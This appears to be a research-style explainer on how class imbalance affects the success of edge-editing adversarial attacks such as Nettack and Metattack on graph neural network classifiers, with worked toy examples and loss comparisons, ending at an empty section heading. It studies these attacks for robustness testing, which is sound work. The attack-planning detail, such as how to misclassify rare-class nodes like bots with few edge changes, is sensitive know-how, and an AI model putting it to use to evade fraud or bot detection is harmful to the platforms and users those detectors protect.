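# Class imbalance and the success of adversarial attacks on graph neural networks

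## Node classification, skewed labels and attacks on graph structure

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, such as papers linked by citations or social network accounts linked by friendships. A graph neural network (GNN) is a model that classifies a node from its own features and those of its neighbours. Typical uses are sorting papers by topic and finding bots among users. Because a node's classification depends partly on its neighbours' features, someone who controls a few edges can change the prediction without altering the node's own features. A structural attack adds or removes edges to cause misclassification.

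*Imbalanced node classification on graphs with graph neural networks* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes real-world graphs as usually imbalanced, with enough data for some classes and too little for others. Class imbalance is a large difference in the number of nodes per class, whether in the training labels, the whole graph or both. Classes with few nodes are called minority classes, and those with many are called majority classes. The minority class is often the one people care about, as in bot detection. Researchers have studied imbalance and structural attacks at length, but mostly separately.

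### Learning from a few labels

Node classification usually involves one graph, with features for every node but labels for only a few. The model learns from the labelled nodes and predicts the classes of the rest. Kipf and Welling (2016) introduced the graph convolutional network (GCN), still a common target in attack studies, in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*. They trained it on 20 labels per class. Cora, a citation graph of 2,708 papers on seven topics, therefore had 140 labels, or 5.2% of the nodes. Pubmed, with 19,717 papers in three classes, had 60, or 0.3%.

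One layer of a GCN computes

$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\,\tilde{A}\,\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\,H^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\right)$$

$H^{(l)}$ has one row of numbers per node, and in the first layer these are the node's features. $\tilde{A}$ is the adjacency matrix, with a 1 wherever an edge joins two nodes, plus a 1 that links each node to itself. $\tilde{D}$ is a diagonal matrix of the row sums of $\tilde{A}$, so its entry $d_v$ is the number of neighbours of node $v$ plus one. Training adjusts the weights $W^{(l)}$, and $\sigma$ is a non-linear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. For each node $v$, the layer adds up the rows of $v$ and its neighbours, giving neighbour $u$ the weight $1/\sqrt{d_v d_u}$, and applies the same $W^{(l)}$ to every node. Kipf and Welling stack two layers, so each node's output depends on nodes up to two edges away, and a final softmax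 turns scores into class probabilities. Their training loss is the cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the probability of the true class falls, summed over the labelled nodes only.

Six accounts on a social network can illustrate this. A, B, C and D are genuine, and E and F are bots. The friendships are A–B, A–C, B–C, C–D, D–E and E–F. Each account has the feature vector (1, 0) if its profile looks genuine or (0, 1) if it looks automated, and in this example all six profiles match the truth. The model has a single layer and $W$ is the identity matrix, so the two outputs are a "genuine" score and a "bot" score. Bot E has two neighbours, D and F. Its own features add 1/3 to its bot score and F adds $1/\sqrt{6}$, about 0.41, for a total of 0.74. D adds 1/3 to its genuine score, for a total of 0.33, so the model correctly classifies E as a bot.

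The classification margin is the score of the true class minus the highest score of any other class, so a negative margin means an error. For node E, the margin is 0.41. Researchers compute margins from raw scores, probabilities or log-probabilities. This choice changes the margin's scale but not its sign, so margins from two papers may not be comparable. Homophily is the share of a node's neighbours that belong to its class, which for E is one half.

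Now let an attacker try to pass E off as genuine. The budget is the number of edge changes the attacker may make.

| Edge changes | Genuine score of E | Bot score of E | Margin | Homophily of E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.33 | 0.74 | 0.41 | 1/2 |
| remove E–F | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0 |
| add A–E | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.06 | 1/3 |
| remove E–F, add A–E | 0.62 | 0.33 | −0.29 | 0 |

No single edit to this graph is enough for the attack to succeed, because the lowest margin one edit can produce is 0.06. An attack with a budget of two edits succeeds. This is a toy example with hand-picked weights, so it doesn't support conclusions about real graphs, but real attacks exploit the same mechanism.

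### Few labels or few nodes

The imbalance ratio is the size of the largest class divided by that of the smallest, but papers differ on whether size means the number of labelled samples or the size of the class in the whole graph. *Class-Imbalanced Learning on Graphs* (Ma, Tian and colleagues, 2023) defines the ratio over labelled samples, but the range of 2 to 18 it reports for common datasets is based on class sizes in the whole graph. *IGL-Bench* (Qin, Yuan and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for learning on imbalanced graphs, counts only labelled samples. *GraphSMOTE* (Zhao, Zhang and Wang, 2021) inverts the ratio, so its 1:30 is a ratio of 30 under the definition above.

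A class can have few training labels without having few nodes in the graph, and the reverse is also true. If only A and F among the six accounts are labeled, the labels are balanced, although the graph has twice as many genuine accounts as bots. If two more bots are added and A, B, C and F are labeled, the graph is balanced but the labels are split 3 to 1.

The label ratio and the graph ratio also differ in the standard benchmarks. Cora with 20 labels per class has a label ratio of 1. Going by the shares that Ma and colleagues list, its largest class has about 818 papers and its smallest about 180, a graph ratio of 4.5. To study imbalance, researchers often keep this graph and reduce the number of labels in some classes. One such split, in *Overcoming Class Imbalance* (2024), gives four classes of Cora 20 labels each and the other three classes 2 each, which raises the label ratio to 10 without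 changing any nodes or edges. Zhao and colleagues pick the three minority classes at random, so even the class with about 818 papers can be a "minority class" in their experiments.

According to Ma and colleagues, another procedure, long-tailed sampling, also cuts the number of nodes per class while keeping as many connections as possible. The long-tailed version of Cora in *Overcoming Class Imbalance* has 341 training labels in the largest class and 3 in the smallest, a ratio of about 114. Some graphs are imbalanced in both class sizes and labels from the start. The Twitter graph that Zhao and colleagues use has 61,122 genuine users and 2,045 bots, and since they draw a random quarter of the accounts for training, the labels are about as skewed as the graph.

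The difference between label counts and node counts should matter for a structural attack, because they enter the model at different points. Label counts determine how many terms each class contributes to the training loss. Node counts affect which neighbours a node is likely to have and how many nodes of other classes an attacker can connect it to. These effects follow from the layer rule and the loss, but nobody seems to have measured them separately under attack. A tester should at least report the class ratios for both labels and nodes.

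*A Comprehensive Survey on Imbalanced Data Learning* (2025) distinguishes class imbalance from imbalance in node degree (the number of neighbours) and from topology imbalance, which concerns where the labelled nodes sit in the graph. A balanced label count therefore doesn't guarantee a balanced model. In an example from *Topology-Imbalance Learning for Semi-Supervised Node Classification* (2021), the classes have equal label counts, but the boundary between their areas of influence still shifts from its true place purely because of the labelled nodes' positions.

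### What the attacker does and knows

An evasion attack changes the graph after the model is trained, while a poisoning attack changes it before training, so the model learns from the altered graph. The six-account example was evasion, since $W$ stayed fixed. Poisoning is harder to plan because every edge change also alters the weights that training will produce, but it is arguably the more natural setting when labelled and unlabelled nodes share one graph and the owner retrains on it.

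A targeted attack tries to make the model misclassify chosen nodes, while an untargeted attack tries to lower the model's performance over the whole graph. A fraudster who wants one account classified as legitimate needs only a targeted attack.

Attackers also differ in what they know. Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, distinguish white-box attackers, who have the model's parameters and the labels, from black-box attackers, who have neither. Grey-box attackers fall in between, with access to the training data and labels but not the model. A grey-box attacker can train a surrogate model, use it to choose which edges to change, and hope that the changes also work against the victim model. Most of the attacks discussed below work this way.

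*Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) objects that a real adversary may be unable to rewrite arbitrary edges. For example, a bot can send friend requests, but it can hardly delete a friendship between two strangers.

### Nettack and Metattack

Nettack, which Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, presented as the first study of its kind, is a targeted attack. Its surrogate is a two-layer GCN without the non-linear function, so the class scores reduce to $\hat{A}^2XW$, where $\hat{A}$ is the normalised adjacency matrix and $X$ the features. For a target node $v_0$ with class $c_{old}$, Nettack maximises

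$$\max_{c \neq c_{old}} [\hat{A}^2XW]_{v_0c} - [\hat{A}^2XW]_{v_0c_{old}}$$

which is the surrogate's classification margin with the sign reversed. The algorithm is greedy. It scores every permitted change to an edge or a feature, makes the one that raises this quantity most, and repeats until the budget runs out, rejecting changes that would visibly distort the graph's distribution of degrees. With a budget of the target's degree plus two, and with the victim retrained on the altered graph, the share of targets that a GCN classified correctly fell from 0.90 to 0.01 on Cora-ML, a citation graph of 2,810 papers. When the attacker could alter only neighbours of the target, and not the target itself, the share fell to 0.67. (The authors picked targets by margin and at random, without regard to class.) The budget matters a great deal to such numbers: with a single change, Ngo and colleagues found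 that Nettack made a GCN misclassify about 30% of their targets on Cora under evasion and 33% under poisoning.

The attack usually called Metattack is untargeted and works by poisoning. Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, write it as one optimisation inside another:

$$\min_{\hat{G}} \; \mathcal{L}_{atk}\left(f_{\theta^*}(\hat{G})\right) \quad \text{with} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} \mathcal{L}_{train}\left(f_{\theta}(\hat{G})\right)$$

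The inner problem is ordinary training on the altered graph $\hat{G}$, and the outer problem is to find the graph that most harms the trained model. The attack treats the graph as a hyperparameter. It differentiates through the whole training run of a surrogate to get a "meta-gradient" for every possible edge, then flips the most damaging edge, one at a time. The attacker lacks the test labels, so $\mathcal{L}_{atk}$ has to be a stand-in. It is the negative of either the loss on the training nodes or the loss on the unlabelled nodes using the surrogate's predicted labels, and both have weaknesses. With the predicted-label version, changing 5% of the edges of Cora-ML, about 400, raised the GCN's error from 16.6% to 24.5%. About four in five changes were insertions, mostly between nodes of different classes. In one test with 25% of the edges altered, the accuracy of a model trained on the clean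 graph fell only from 0.85 to 0.83. The damage came through training, so an evasion test with the same edges would have missed it.

### What a tester has to find out

No published experiment appears to vary the class imbalance of a graph and measure how often structural attacks succeed. Ngo and colleagues ran more than 453,000 experiments for their benchmark, but they selected target nodes by degree, by margin and at random, without regard to class.

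The closest results come from other settings and are mixed. *RPP* (2026) tests backdoor attacks, which plant a hidden trigger in the training data, against classifiers of handwritten digits. The success rate of one attack rose from 13.8% on balanced data to 21.8% at an imbalance ratio of 200, though it rose by less than a percentage point at a ratio of 10. Three other attacks also became more successful with imbalance. Images have no edges, however, so these results do not cover attacks on graph structure. *Dagger* (2026) studies GNNs, but its attack is model stealing, in which the attacker trains a copy of a model from its answers. Spreading the attacker's queries more evenly over the classes did not reliably help the attack, and it made the attack less effective against some victim models. It is reasonable to hypothesize that imbalance makes attacks easier, but these results do not establish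 it.

Anyone testing robustness on an imbalanced graph therefore needs to know which nodes are weak, what the attack optimises, and whether the measurement would show harm to a rare class.

Nodes can be vulnerable for reasons that are easily confused with class size. In *Topological Effects on Attacks Against Vertex Classification* (2020), choosing the labelled training nodes better often at least doubled the budget that Nettack needed. *Mitigating the Structural Bias in Graph Adversarial Defenses* (2025) observes that defences protect nodes with few neighbours less well. If the nodes of a minority class also have few neighbours, or are far from any labelled node, a high attack success rate against them is weak evidence about the effect of imbalance itself.

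The attack's objective matters because Nettack targets one node, while Metattack sums a loss over many. A tester who never selects a bot as Nettack's target therefore learns nothing about how vulnerable bots are to it. In a graph with thirty genuine users per bot, nearly all the terms in Metattack's loss belong to genuine users, but where its edge changes fall has to be checked in each run.

The attack success rate is the share of attacked nodes, correctly classified before the attack, that the model misclassifies after it. Researchers more often judge untargeted attacks by plain accuracy, which Ma and colleagues criticise as biased towards the majority class. Balanced accuracy, the average of the per-class accuracies, counts each class equally. On the Twitter graph of Zhao and colleagues, a GNN with no correction for imbalance reached an accuracy of 0.967, slightly below the 0.968 that a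 rule labelling every account genuine would score. If an attack hid every bot on that graph from a perfect detector, accuracy would drop from 100% to 96.8%, while balanced accuracy would drop to 50%.

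## Why nodes of rare classes can need fewer edge changes to be misclassified

A node that starts with a small classification margin takes few edge changes to misclassify, so anything that shrinks the margins of minority nodes should make them easier to attack. Researchers have described several such effects: the majority dominates training, minority nodes have more neighbours from other classes, labelled nodes of their own class are harder to reach, and repeated aggregation blends them into the majority. These studies measured errors on clean graphs and did not attack any models, so linking those errors to the number of edge changes an attack needs requires a separate argument.

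### The majority dominates training

*Tackling the Imbalance for GNNs* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2021) splits the training loss into a majority part and a minority part, and points out that the majority part largely determines the gradients. Suppose one class has 20 labelled nodes and another has 2. A change to the weights that lowers the loss on each of the 20 nodes by 0.1 reduces the total loss even if it raises the loss on each of the other two by 0.9. *GraphSB* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result, that the expected gradient from a minority node, relative to that from a majority node, is inversely proportional to the imbalance ratio. The proof assumes that the weight of a path through the graph does not depend on node degrees, which is hard to reconcile with a GCN's degree-based weights.

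Class imbalance shifts the decision boundary. In *Topology-Imbalance Learning for Semi-Supervised Node Classification*, Chen, Lin and colleagues studied this shift with label propagation, a simple method that spreads the known labels along edges and gives each node the class that reaches it most strongly. Its predictions on Cora largely agree with those of a GCN, so they use it to approximate the GCN's boundary. When they drew training nodes uniformly at random, the larger class got more labels and the boundary moved into the smaller class's region. Nodes of the smaller class that lie between the true boundary and the shifted one are misclassified, while those just beyond the shifted boundary are still classified correctly, but with small margins.

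GNNs perform much worse on clean graphs when the class imbalance is strong. Chen and colleagues report macro-F1, a score that combines precision and recall and is averaged over classes. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2024) report balanced accuracy in *Class-Imbalanced Graph Learning without Class Rebalancing*, and *GraphSB* reports the AUC, which measures how well a model's scores rank the members of a class above other nodes. All the results below are for GNNs with no correction for imbalance.

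| Source | Graph | Measure | At the lower ratio | At the higher ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Cora | macro-F1 | 60.9 (ratio 5) | 41.0 (ratio 10) |
| Chen and colleagues | Pubmed | macro-F1 | 61.0 (ratio 5) | 49.7 (ratio 10) |
| Liu and colleagues | Cora | balanced accuracy | 61.6 (ratio 10) | 52.7 (ratio 20) |
| Liu and colleagues | Pubmed | balanced accuracy | 64.2 (ratio 10) | 60.8 (ratio 20) |
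| *GraphSB* | Cora | AUC | 0.925 (ratio 1.1) | 0.843 (ratio 10) |

Only the ratio of training labels changed and the graphs were otherwise the same, so the drops cannot come from changes in the neighbourhoods. The AUC hardly depends on where the threshold lies, so it should have stayed nearly flat if a shifted boundary were the only problem. It did so up to a ratio of 3.3, where it was still 0.907, but then it fell, so the scores themselves seem to get worse at strong imbalance.

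### More neighbours from other classes

Liang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Heterophily-Based Graph Neural Network for Imbalanced Classification*, computed the average homophily of each class and found it lower in the minority classes of Cora. They examined four graphs but show the class-by-class result only for Cora. An average over the whole graph would not reveal this difference between classes. By their figures, Cora has an imbalance ratio of 4.5 and a homophily of 0.810, while Coauthor CS, a co-authorship graph of computer scientists, has a ratio of 35 and almost the same homophily, 0.808.

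In a graph with two classes, minority nodes may need fewer edge changes to be misclassified because a larger share of their neighbours tends to come from the other class. Every edge between the classes has one end in each, so if the majority has five times as many nodes, the average minority node has five times as many cross-class edges as the average majority node. Suppose nodes of both classes have 10 neighbours on average, and a majority node has 0.4 neighbours from the minority. Then a minority node has 2 from the majority, and homophily is about 0.96 in the majority and 0.8 in the minority. The minority can match the majority's homophily only if its nodes also have five times as many own-class edges on average. The argument is weaker with more than two classes, because two large classes can also have many edges between them.

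Liu and colleagues prove a stronger version for a stochastic block model, a random graph in which two nodes share an edge with probability $p$ if they are in the same class and $q$ otherwise. With an imbalance ratio of $\rho$, a minority node has on average $\rho q/p$ other-class neighbours for each own-class neighbour, and a majority node has $q/(\rho p)$. These values differ by a factor of $\rho^2$, which is 25 when $\rho = 5$. The gap is wider than in the counting argument because minority nodes in this model also have fewer neighbours of their own class.

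On Pubmed, the neighbourhoods of a minority class contained 1.357 other-class nodes per own-class node, compared with 0.179 for a majority class. A GCN's accuracy fell as this ratio rose, and it fell further in the minority class. But the harm was concentrated in a small fraction of minority nodes, those with at least as many other-class nodes around them as own-class ones, so the class average describes a typical minority node poorly.

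Wang, Xiong and colleagues examined five benchmark graphs with a finer measure, the label difference index. It measures how far the mix of classes among a node's neighbours is from a neighbourhood made up entirely of the node's own class, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a given homophily, the index is higher if the remaining neighbours all come from one class than if they come from several. This makes it useful for studying attacks, because only the strongest of the rival classes affects the margin. An attacker with a fixed budget should usually do better by connecting the target to nodes of one other class than by spreading the edges over many.

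Small classes generally had a higher index and a lower accuracy on these five graphs. One class of the Flickr graph had a low index but was still hard to classify, which Wang, Xiong and colleagues attributed to the majority dominating the loss. In Citeseer, a citation graph, they also found majority nodes with a high index and minority nodes with a low one. A node's class is therefore some guide to its neighbourhood, but a weak one for any single node.

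### Few labelled nodes of the same class within reach

Some nodes have labelled nodes within the GCN's reach, but only from other classes. On Pubmed, Liu and colleagues found this for 4.0% of the nodes in a minority class and 0.4% in a majority class. Even in the minority class this affects few nodes, so it can explain only a small part of the class's errors.

In their block model, this disparity grows exponentially with the imbalance ratio, and extra minority labels barely reduce it. Removing it on Cora would require labeling more than 99.99999% of the smallest class, which means all of its about 180 papers. This figure assumes that the labeled nodes are chosen at random. Deliberately labeling nodes in poorly served parts of the graph should work much better. The earlier finding that a better choice of training nodes often at least doubled the budget Nettack needed supports this.

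Chen and colleagues also measured how much the position of the labels matters. They scored each labelled node's conflict by how much influence from labelled nodes of other classes a random walk from it would meet. Over 50 randomly chosen training sets, the total of these scores had a correlation of −0.618 with a GCN's performance. With equal label counts on Pubmed, the GCN's F1 score, weighted by class size, was 78.3 for training sets with little conflict and 72.1 for those with a lot. This difference is about as large as some of the drops in the table above, so a tester who compares two label ratios using one random split for each could easily mistake it for an effect of class imbalance.

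### Repeated averaging

*GraphSB* contains a theorem that the distance between the centres of the minority and majority classes shrinks exponentially with the number of layers. Its example uses $p = 0.5$, $q = 0.1$ and an imbalance ratio of 10, so a third of a minority node's neighbours share its class, compared with 98% for a majority node.

If each node simply takes the average of its neighbours, one round multiplies the distance between the class centres by

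$$h_{min} + h_{maj} - 1$$

where $h_{min}$ and $h_{maj}$ are the homophilies of the two classes. In the example this is 0.333 + 0.980 − 1, or 0.313. With the same $p$ and $q$ but equal classes, it would be 0.667. Two layers would then leave 44% of the original distance in the balanced graph and 10% in the imbalanced one. Nearly all of the movement is on the minority's side. If minority nodes start at +1 and majority nodes at −1, a single round takes the average minority node to −0.33 and the average majority node only to −0.96.

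A smaller distance between the class centres does not necessarily lead to more errors. Averaging also makes nodes within a class more alike, and any threshold between −0.33 and −0.96 would still separate the two centres. Trained weights can also increase the distance again, so the theorem needs the assumption that they do not increase it enough to cancel the shrinkage.

There is some direct evidence that depth hurts nodes in mixed neighbourhoods. Wang, Xiong and colleagues added layers one at a time to a GCN and to a graph attention network (GAT), a GNN that learns how much weight to give each neighbour. On Citeseer, the nodes that each added layer caused to be misclassified nearly always had a higher average label difference index than the nodes classified correctly before that layer was added. The paper did not split this result by class. For the usual two-layer GCN, I expect depth to matter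 less than the neighbourhoods themselves.

### From small margins to edge changes

A small model that reduces a GNN to averaging over neighbours can express these effects as numbers of edges. This is a drastic simplification, but earlier research also traces the weakness to averaging. *Understanding the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) cites one study that attributes the success of attacks on GCNs to their use of a weighted mean, and another that attributes it to an increase in connections between unlike nodes.

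Let every minority node have the feature +1 and every majority node −1. A node has degree $d$ and homophily $h$, and its score is the mean of its neighbours' features. With a fair boundary, the model predicts "minority" when the score is above 0. Suppose the majority's dominance in training raises that threshold to $b$. A minority node has a score of $2h-1$, so its margin is $2h-1-b$, while a majority node's margin is $2h-1+b$.

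The attacker adds $k$ edges from a minority node to majority nodes. The sum of the neighbours' features falls by $k$ while their number rises by $k$, so the model makes an error when

$$\frac{d(2h-1)-k}{d+k} < b \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad k > \frac{d(2h-1-b)}{1+b}$$

The same steps for a majority node, with $k$ new minority neighbours, give

$$k > \frac{d(2h-1+b)}{1-b}$$

The shift therefore hurts the minority node twice. It starts with a smaller margin, and each added edge also does more damage, because a majority neighbour at −1 lies further from the threshold than a minority neighbour at +1. For nodes with 10 neighbours, the smallest sufficient numbers of added edges are:

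| Shift $b$ | Homophily of minority node | Homophily of majority node | Edges for minority node | Edges for majority node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 7 | 7 |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 5 | 7 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 4 | 11 |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 2 | 11 |

The value 0.2 for $b$ is only an illustration, as nobody seems to have measured $b$ for a trained GNN. The majority node needs 11 changes only if the attacker cannot delete edges. If deletions are allowed, removing 7 of its own-class neighbours is enough to misclassify it, while the minority node still needs 4 changes.

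The closest theory is by Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*. They attacked GNNs on synthetic graphs generated by a known rule, so they could calculate when the edge changes had made another class more likely for the target node. Every GNN they tested sometimes kept its old prediction beyond this point, which they call over-robustness. They also illustrate how a misplaced decision boundary can produce adversarial examples for one class and over-robustness for the other.

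The shift $b$ has this effect in the small model. The minority node is misclassified when it has 8 neighbours from its own class and 6 from the other, even though most of its neighbours still support the correct answer. The majority node is not misclassified until it has 8 from its own class and 13 from the other. Part of its apparent robustness is the model's failure to respond to evidence. However, Gosch and colleagues gave the two classes equal probability. When one class is rarer, even the best possible classifier may favour the larger class on ambiguous nodes, so some of the shift can be justified.

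### Where the argument fails

The number of added edges needed to misclassify a node grows in proportion to its degree. With $b = 0.2$ and a homophily of 0.8, a minority node with 30 neighbours needs 11 added edges, the same number as a majority node with 10 neighbours. Minority nodes have fewer neighbours in the block model, but a real minority may consist of hubs, so a test that ignores degree will mix the effect of class rarity with that of degree.

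A minority class can also be tightly connected. If bots befriend only each other, their homophily is 1. With no shift, misclassifying a bot with 10 neighbours then takes 11 added edges, while misclassifying a genuine user with 10 neighbours and a homophily of 0.8 takes 7. With a shift of 0.2, the bot takes 7 and the genuine user 11, so a strong enough bias in training can make bots easier to misclassify even when all their neighbours are bots. Whether fraudulent accounts cluster like this varies between datasets.

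The boundary can also shift the other way, into the large class. Chen and colleagues found that this happens when every class has the same number of labels, because the small class is then more likely to have labelled nodes close to the class border. The standard Cora split labels 20 nodes per class, which is about 11% of the smallest class and 2.4% of the largest. If $b$ is −0.2, the numbers in the third row of the table swap, so misclassifying the minority node takes 11 edges and misclassifying the majority node takes 4. Rebalanced training could have a similar effect. A class that is small in the graph but has as many labels as the others may therefore be harder to attack.

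The small model does not apply to some graphs, such as Chameleon, Squirrel and Actor in the benchmark of Qin and colleagues. Their homophilies are 0.22 or 0.23, so the model would misclassify the average node before any attack. A real GNN can learn that certain classes tend to link to certain others, and then another neighbour of a different class may even help it classify a node. On these three graphs, a GCN trained with mildly imbalanced labels was right only 17% to 26% of the time, which leaves few correct predictions for an attacker to change.

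Finally, the attack success rate may leave out the weakest minority nodes, because it counts only nodes that were classified correctly before the attack. With $b = 0.2$, any minority node with a homophily below 0.6 is already misclassified, so the minority nodes that are counted have higher homophily than their class as a whole. A class with very low clean accuracy could therefore have an unremarkable attack success rate.

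### Poisoning a class with few labels

The discussion so far has assumed a fixed decision boundary, as in an evasion attack, but a poisoning attacker can move it. Citing earlier work, *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (2026) describes poisoning as the more damaging kind of attack, but that comparison does not separate rare classes from common ones.

Nodes of rare classes may need fewer edge changes to be misclassified because a class with two labelled nodes is more likely than a class with twenty to have regions that depend on a single labelled node. *A Unified Framework for Data Poisoning Attack to Graph-based Semi-supervised Learning* (2019) gives an example in which three unlabelled nodes lie close to one labelled node and far from all the others. Label propagation gives all three that node's label, so changing the label changes the prediction for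 all three. The attack in the example changes a label, but an attacker who can edit edges might get the same result by disconnecting the three nodes from their labelled node and connecting them to a labelled node of another class.

Having few labelled nodes in a class also gives the attacker more control over the decision boundary. Suppose a model places its threshold halfway between the average scores of the labelled nodes in the two classes. The minority has 2 labelled nodes and the majority has 20, all with 10 neighbours and a homophily of 0.8. The minority average is 0.6 and the majority average is −0.6, so the threshold is 0. If the attacker deletes the two majority neighbours of each labelled minority node, which takes four deletions, both nodes score 1 and the threshold moves to 0.2. The attacker can then make the model misclassify any other minority node with 10 neighbours and a homophily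 of 0.8 by adding 4 edges instead of 7, even though the deletions did not change that node's own edges. Moving the threshold equally far in the other direction by the same method would take 40 deletions.

The direction of the effect is less certain than its size. Under the halfway rule, connecting the labelled minority nodes to the majority would lower their average score and move the threshold in the minority's favour. A GNN trained on cross-entropy does not follow this rule, and may fail to fit two labelled nodes that look like the majority. In both cases, each labelled minority node makes up half of the evidence about its class, while each labelled majority node makes up a twentieth. No published experiment seems to have measured how much this helps poisoning attacks, but a tester can record how many of the changed edges touch labelled minority nodes.

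## How standard attack objectives spread edge changes over classes

A small margin makes a node easy to attack, but an untargeted attacker has one budget for the whole graph, and the attack objective influences which edges the attacker changes. Standard objectives sum a loss over nodes without regard to class. Researchers have measured how the choice of objective affects overall accuracy, but apparently not how it divides the damage between large and small classes, so most conclusions about classes have to be derived.

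### A sum over nodes

An untargeted attacker wants as many misclassified nodes as possible. That number changes in jumps and has no useful gradient, so the attacker maximises a smooth stand-in:

$$\max_{\hat{G}} \; \sum_{v} \ell(m_v)$$

Here $m_v$ is the classification margin of node $v$, computed from raw scores, and $\ell$ grows as the margin falls. Each node contributes one term, so the number of terms from a class is proportional to its size. On Cora, the largest class supplies about 30% of the terms and the smallest about 7%.

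These shares hold only if the sum covers the whole graph. One version of Metattack's loss covers only the training nodes, so if their labels are balanced, every class has the same number of terms, however skewed the graph is. In the predicted-label version, the number of terms per class follows the class sizes in the graph. A tester should report which version the attack used.

Having more terms does not translate directly into receiving more edge changes. The gain from changing an edge $e$ is approximately

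$$\sum_{v} w(m_v)\left(-\frac{\partial m_v}{\partial e}\right), \qquad w(m) = -\ell'(m)$$

where $w$ is the pull of a node with margin $m$, and the other factor is how much the edge change lowers that node's margin. In an evasion attack on a two-layer GCN, an edge affects only nodes close to its ends, so for most nodes this second factor is zero. The attacker compares many small local sums. A majority that is ten times larger offers more places to look for a good edge, but it does not outvote the minority ten to one on any particular edge.

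Poisoning alters the model's weights, which affect every node, so the number of errors it causes depends on class sizes. Suppose that moving the decision boundary one way would misclassify 5% of 1,000 majority nodes, and moving it the other way would misclassify 30% of 100 minority nodes. The first move causes 50 errors and the second 30, so an attacker who counts errors prefers the first, even though it lowers balanced accuracy by only 2.5 points and the second lowers it by 15. But the second move may take far fewer edge changes if the minority has very few labels, so the better choice for this attacker probably depends on the graph.

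In a graph with two classes, an edge inserted between them gives both a minority node and a majority node a neighbour from the wrong class. If the attacker inserts 100 such edges into a graph with 1,000 majority and 100 minority nodes, the average minority node gains one wrong-class neighbour and the average majority node gains 0.1. The minority could therefore be harmed more per node even if nearly all the terms in the objective belong to the majority. With more than two classes, many of the inserted edges may join two large classes instead. Because each edge has two ends, testers can learn little about which class the attack harmed by counting changed edges by class. The number of newly misclassified nodes in each class is a better measure.

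### Cross-entropy and margin losses

With two classes, the cross-entropy of a node with margin $m$ is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, and its pull is

$$w(m) = \frac{1}{1+e^{m}}$$

With two classes, the gradient of a node's cross-entropy loss with respect to its margin has a magnitude of 0.12 at a margin of 2, 0.5 at the boundary and 0.88 at a margin of −2. A node that is wrong by 2 therefore has about seven times the weight in the gradient of one that is right by 2. This weighting is useful in training, because the model should correct its worst errors first, but it wastes edge changes in an attack, because making a misclassified node more wrong does not lower accuracy.

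*Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) describes an evasion attack on Pubmed with cross-entropy as the objective and a budget of 1% of the edges. The attack wasted much of this budget on nodes that a one-layer GCN had already misclassified. On large graphs, the loss often rose while accuracy stayed the same. *Towards More Practical Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (Ma, Ding and Mei, 2020) had reported a similar gap for attacks on node features, where stronger changes kept raising the loss but stopped raising the error rate.

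As a remedy, Geisler and colleagues proposed the tanh-margin loss, $\tanh(-m)$. Its pull is $\text{sech}^2(m)$, which is 1 at the boundary and 0.07 at a margin of 2 or −2. Cross-entropy uses the logarithm of the correct class's probability $p$. *Towards Reasonable Budget Allocation in Untargeted Graph Structure Attacks via Gradient Debias* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2023) instead lowers $p$ itself, which makes the pull $p(1-p)$. The table compares these losses with two others for a graph with two classes.

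| Loss | Pull at −2 | Pull at −0.5 | Pull at 0.5 | Pull at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| Masked cross-entropy (correct nodes only) | 0 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| Carlini–Wagner (margin of correct nodes) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Tanh margin | 0.07 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.07 |
| Probability | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.10 |

Only comparisons within a row matter, because multiplying a loss by a constant does not change which edge has the largest gradient. The last two rows are closely related: since $p = \frac{1}{2}\left(1+\tanh\frac{m}{2}\right)$, the probability loss is a tanh-margin loss stretched to twice the width. *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* (2026) uses a sigmoid loss with the same shape and takes a plain average over all nodes and labels, so if few accounts are criminal, few of the terms come from them.

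Geisler and colleagues prove that a greedy attacker reaches the best possible result if the loss has zero gradient for misclassified nodes and the largest gradient for nodes with the smallest positive margins. The proof assumes that the attacked nodes do not influence one another and that the number of edge changes a node needs depends only on its margin. For two classes, masked cross-entropy meets both conditions on the loss. The Carlini–Wagner loss also has zero gradient for misclassified nodes, but its gradient is equally large for all correctly classified ones, so in the worst case the attacker uses the whole budget on confidently classified nodes without flipping any.

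In their experiments on Pubmed, masked cross-entropy roughly doubled the drop in accuracy caused by a greedy attack. It hardly helped projected gradient descent (PGD), which adjusts many candidate edges in small steps before settling on a final set. They suggest that a node just past the decision boundary stops contributing to the gradient, so the next step may weaken the edge changes that moved it there, and the node crosses back. The tanh margin avoids this because nodes on both sides of the boundary contribute to its gradient.

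The second assumption in the proof is doubtful for skewed graphs, because degree matters too and can differ between classes. *Attacking Graph Foundation Models Through Their Shared Representation* (2026) divides a node's margin by its sensitivity to the attack to get the smallest sufficient budget. This calculation treats edge changes as continuous and ignores interactions between nodes, but it implies that two tasks with the same clean accuracy need not be equally easy to attack if their margins are distributed differently. The same should hold for two classes.

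### A worked example with a rare class

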